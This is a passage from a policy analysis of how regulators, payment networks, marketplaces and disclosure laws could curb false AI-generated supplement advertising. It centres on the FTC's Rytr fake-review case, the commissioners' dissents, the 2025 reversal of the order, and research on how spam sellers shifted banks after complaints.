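Enforcers can shorten the time a claim earns money. Shover and Humphreys suggested that the FDA might require every seller of misbranded CBD drugs to respond within 48 hours, as it did for COVID-19 claims. That would reduce π for sellers that the agency finds and that comply.

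K can also change. Using its scanning system, the British advertising regulator gets far more ads changed or withdrawn in a year than the FDA's letters on supplements have ever reached. But someone still has to judge the studies behind a claim about sleep.

### Rytr and the liability of tool makers

A law that made toolmakers pay for their customers' false ads would raise c at many suppliers at once. The United States briefly tried something close to this with Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate 43 kinds of text, including emails, product descriptions and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review".

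According to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024, Rytr users typed a few keywords, chose a tone and received up to three reviews. When one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr produced a review by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, none of which the user had mentioned. A fake customer review of a sleep capsule would need similar invented details.

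A subscription with unlimited text cost $29 a month. One subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, at less than a tenth of a cent each. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. In all, 24 subscribers each produced more than 10,000 reviews.

The FTC charged that Rytr's review tool was an unfair practice because it was likely to injure consumers without any benefit to outweigh the injury. The agency also accused Rytr of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this theory, a firm breaks the law if it equips someone else to mislead the public, even if it never speaks to consumers.

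Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order barring the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024), three consumer groups asked for stronger remedies that would require such companies to restrict outputs when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law. That would have made a narrow refusal rule a legal duty.

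#### The dissents

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) traced the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The Court held the manufacturer responsible because it gave shops that knew the truth the means to cheat customers who didn't. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards, which were used for illegal lotteries and had no honest use.

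Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool had a legitimate use, since a real customer could use it to draft an honest review. He said the majority's reasoning would also let the FTC pursue makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared the case with the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision, which found the video recorders lawful because people could use them for more than copying protected programmes. In his view, the supplier of a tool with both good and bad uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. He also warned that banning a tool that helps people write threatens free speech.

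Holyoak (2024) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought that even an inaccurate draft could help a reviewer. For example, a pet owner who read in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that it had increased shedding, and say so in the review.

The missing reviews were a serious weakness in the FTC's case. However, the defence that users were drafting honest reviews is much more plausible for a dog owner than for a subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews of removal firms. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples, if used, seemed likely to have been fake. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had traced a few of those subscribers' reviews to the sites where they appeared and shown what Rytr knew about the accounts.

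#### The reversal

Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and that July the White House told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law reported on 22 December that the agency had set the Rytr order aside (*FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). By then the Commission had only two members, both Republicans.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the theory can apply: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, offers an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to deceive. The two commissioners concluded that the complaint had shown none of these. They also rejected the unfairness charge for lack of evidence of injury.

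The reversal leaves some toolmakers exposed. These are probable readings of the order for health advertising, and no court has tested them:

| Product | Probable position of its maker |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot that writes a cure claim on request | Not liable without knowledge of the customer's plans |
| A service that only invents patients and their recoveries | Liable, because the product has no honest use |
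| A supplier that sends sellers ready-made false claims | Liable for its own deceptive material |
| A video tool whose staff know an account sells pills with fake doctors and keep serving it | Liable, because of what they know |

Responsibility is harder to assign when a general chatbot adds "clinically tested" to a seller's copy without being asked, because the seller requested the copy but not the false claim. Holyoak's view that Rytr's drafts were not Rytr's own statements suggests that the user is responsible, though she was discussing a tool whose users chose the tone and decided what to post.

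The knowledge test may also discourage developers from reviewing suspicious accounts, because reviews produce evidence of what customers are doing and a company without records can more easily plead ignorance. The phrase "reason to know" limits that strategy, but a few logged warnings would still be easier to prove than a general suspicion.

Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it. The day it set aside the Rytr order, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies under its rule on reviews, which already covered fake reviews generated by AI, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The agency thus lifted its order against the toolmaker while pressing the businesses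 that use fake reviews.

That fits what Ferguson said two days after his dissent. In the Ferguson ICPEN Remarks, given to a network of consumer-protection agencies, he treated false deepfake endorsements and misleading AI-made product videos as matters for the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece, that consumer-protection liability also extends to what a company's autonomous agents do. On that view, a supplement firm could not avoid liability by blaming the agent that wrote and posted its ads.

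Hogan Lovells expects more enforcement by states, but a state that ordered AI companies to change their models' answers might meet federal resistance. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports a proposed FTC policy from July 2026, under which companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with state AI laws could be charged with deceiving consumers. A refusal that openly cites the FTC's own evidence rule seems easier to defend than a silent change to an answer.

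Toolmakers that also sell advertising could face more pressure. In September 2026 the FTC asked whether to update its rules on impersonation scams, according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. It was concerned about ad-optimisation tools that help scammers while letting technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". An impersonation rule could cover an ad with a deepfaked professor, but probably not an ordinary seller's exaggerated claim about turmeric.

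### Payment firms

Generative AI has made videos and scripts cheaper to produce, but it hasn't made it easier to accept card payments. Every card sale goes through the merchant's bank, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the customer's bank. The merchant's bank carries the risk if the merchant disappears, so it investigates new clients and charges risky ones more.

Krebs on Security (2012) explains how outsiders can use card-network contracts, which forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the network warns the merchant's bank, which must contest the complaint or prevent further sales to avoid escalating fines.

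The best evidence comes from researchers who bought spam-advertised drugs, software and other goods to see where the money went. In 2011 they reported that three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95 percent of the spam in their study. In *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), the team followed 40 sales programmes for two years while trademark owners filed complaints against some of the programmes' accounts.

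The researchers recorded what happened to a programme's next order after one of its merchant accounts vanished:

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly led programmes to switch banks, and the share of cases in which no later purchase succeeded barely changed. A forced move could still be expensive, because banks often withheld 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a programme that lost its account could lose that money. A supplement seller with $50,000 in monthly card sales would have $30,000 at stake after six months.

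No purchase succeeded after the complaint in 6 of the 16 cases involving software accounts, compared with 4 of the 32 involving drug accounts. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of the software companies, whose campaign covered every programme and went after each new account as it appeared. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software.

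Sellers adapted to the enforcement. Some drug programmes asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one marketer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were now going through. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Other sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug sales with the wrong category code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent in the last two months of the study. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

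Supplements would be harder to pursue than pirated software, because the complaints in the study came from trademark owners, and a seller of its own brand of turmeric infringes nobody's trademark. One large programme that sold herbal products was still operating through two Chinese banks when the study ended. But a supplement sold with a disease claim is an unapproved drug under American law, so a copy of an FDA warning letter might support a complaint under the card contracts, though nobody appears to have tested this.

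Payment firms can also make serious mistakes. Sellers of legal erotic goods have reported that PayPal and banks froze their money or closed their accounts without warning. Some processors refuse all CBD sellers, including those that make no health claims. A supplement firm with good evidence would need a way to appeal, and a bank's compliance staff are no better able than a chatbot to judge a magnesium trial.

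Payment firms and platforms matter for a seller with throwaway accounts because they can reduce π itself. Closing accounts faster would deter the gummy seller more than having five times as many regulators. This seller earns a dollar of profit, before video costs, for each dollar of ads. If the network closed each account after $150 of spending, instead of the $500 in the earlier example, the profit would no longer cover five AI-made videos and the small risk of a penalty.

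### Marketplaces and competitors

A marketplace can remove the listing and withhold the seller's payments, and it should know who the seller is. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, American online marketplaces must verify the bank and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 of revenue in a year. A regulator could start with those details when it finds a fake doctor linking to a listing. The rule doesn't cover creators who earn commission without selling products themselves, and a seller can stay below the threshold by splitting sales across several accounts.

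Competitors have a reason to look for false ads even without public funding. They know the products, notice when a rival takes their customers and can pay for tests. But like Humann in its suit against Ambrosia, they must prove the claim false or misleading, and suing makes sense only against a rival with money. A company whose own claims are weak has a further reason not to sue, because the defendant will probably examine those claims.

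### Disclosure laws

New York's law on synthetic performers took effect on 9 June 2026. It requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a generated human who is not recognisable as a real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. In the model, with a 1 percent chance of a case, the first-violation penalty adds $10 to the expected penalty.

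Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI generators must put machine-readable marks on their output, although lawmakers agreed to give tools already on the market a few extra months. Businesses that publish deepfakes must say the material is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

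The two laws cover different fakes. New York's definition plainly includes an invented sleep doctor and excludes a recognisable professor whose face someone has altered. The AI Act defines a deepfake as material that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. That definition clearly covers the professor, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers the invented doctor.

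Both laws are easier to enforce than a rule about evidence, since an official only has to show that the performer is artificial and that the ad doesn't say so. Neither requires the health claim to be true. A seller who labels the doctor as artificial can still promise to cure insomnia without breaking the disclosure rule, and the experiments on warnings suggest that many viewers would still absorb the message. The labeling requirement mainly gives platforms and regulators a simple violation to act on when a seller omits the label.

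### The measures side by side

The entries on cost and reach are judgments from the evidence above, since nobody has compared these measures in a single study.

| Measure | Cost | Reach | Likely errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by models | Low per request; developers and honest sellers bear it | Users of tools that refuse; weak against sellers who switch | Refuses supported claims and writes unsupported ones | Good audits of famous falsehoods; none on supplement ads |
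| Liability for toolmakers | High legal costs; may discourage useful tools | Companies within a court's reach; not downloaded models | Punishes makers for customers' conduct | One settled case, which the FTC reversed |
| Ad review by platforms | Moderate; more reviewers cost more | All paid ads; fewer unpaid posts | Blocks honest ads or passes false ones, depending on the threshold | Leaked documents and live examples; no public error rates |
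| FDA warning letters | Low per letter | Few sellers, mostly those with disease claims | Few wrongful letters; many missed sellers | Small follow-ups without comparison groups |
| FTC and state cases | High; cases can last years | Few sellers, but any wording and any tool | Can examine evidence; may misjudge disputed science | Detailed court records; little on wider deterrence |
| Payment complaints | A test purchase and staff time | Sellers who take cards, wherever they live | Can cut off lawful sellers without appeal | Two years of data on drugs and software; none on supplement claims |
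| Marketplace removal | Low per listing | Sellers on that marketplace | Removes lawful listings; sellers return under new names | Surveys of listings; little on what happens after removal |
| Competitor suits | High, but private | Rivals worth suing | Misses false claims that are costly to disprove | Individual cases |
| Disclosure laws | Low for honest advertisers | AI performers and deepfakes, not the health claim | Leaves labelled false claims alone | Experiments suggest weak effects on belief; the laws are new |
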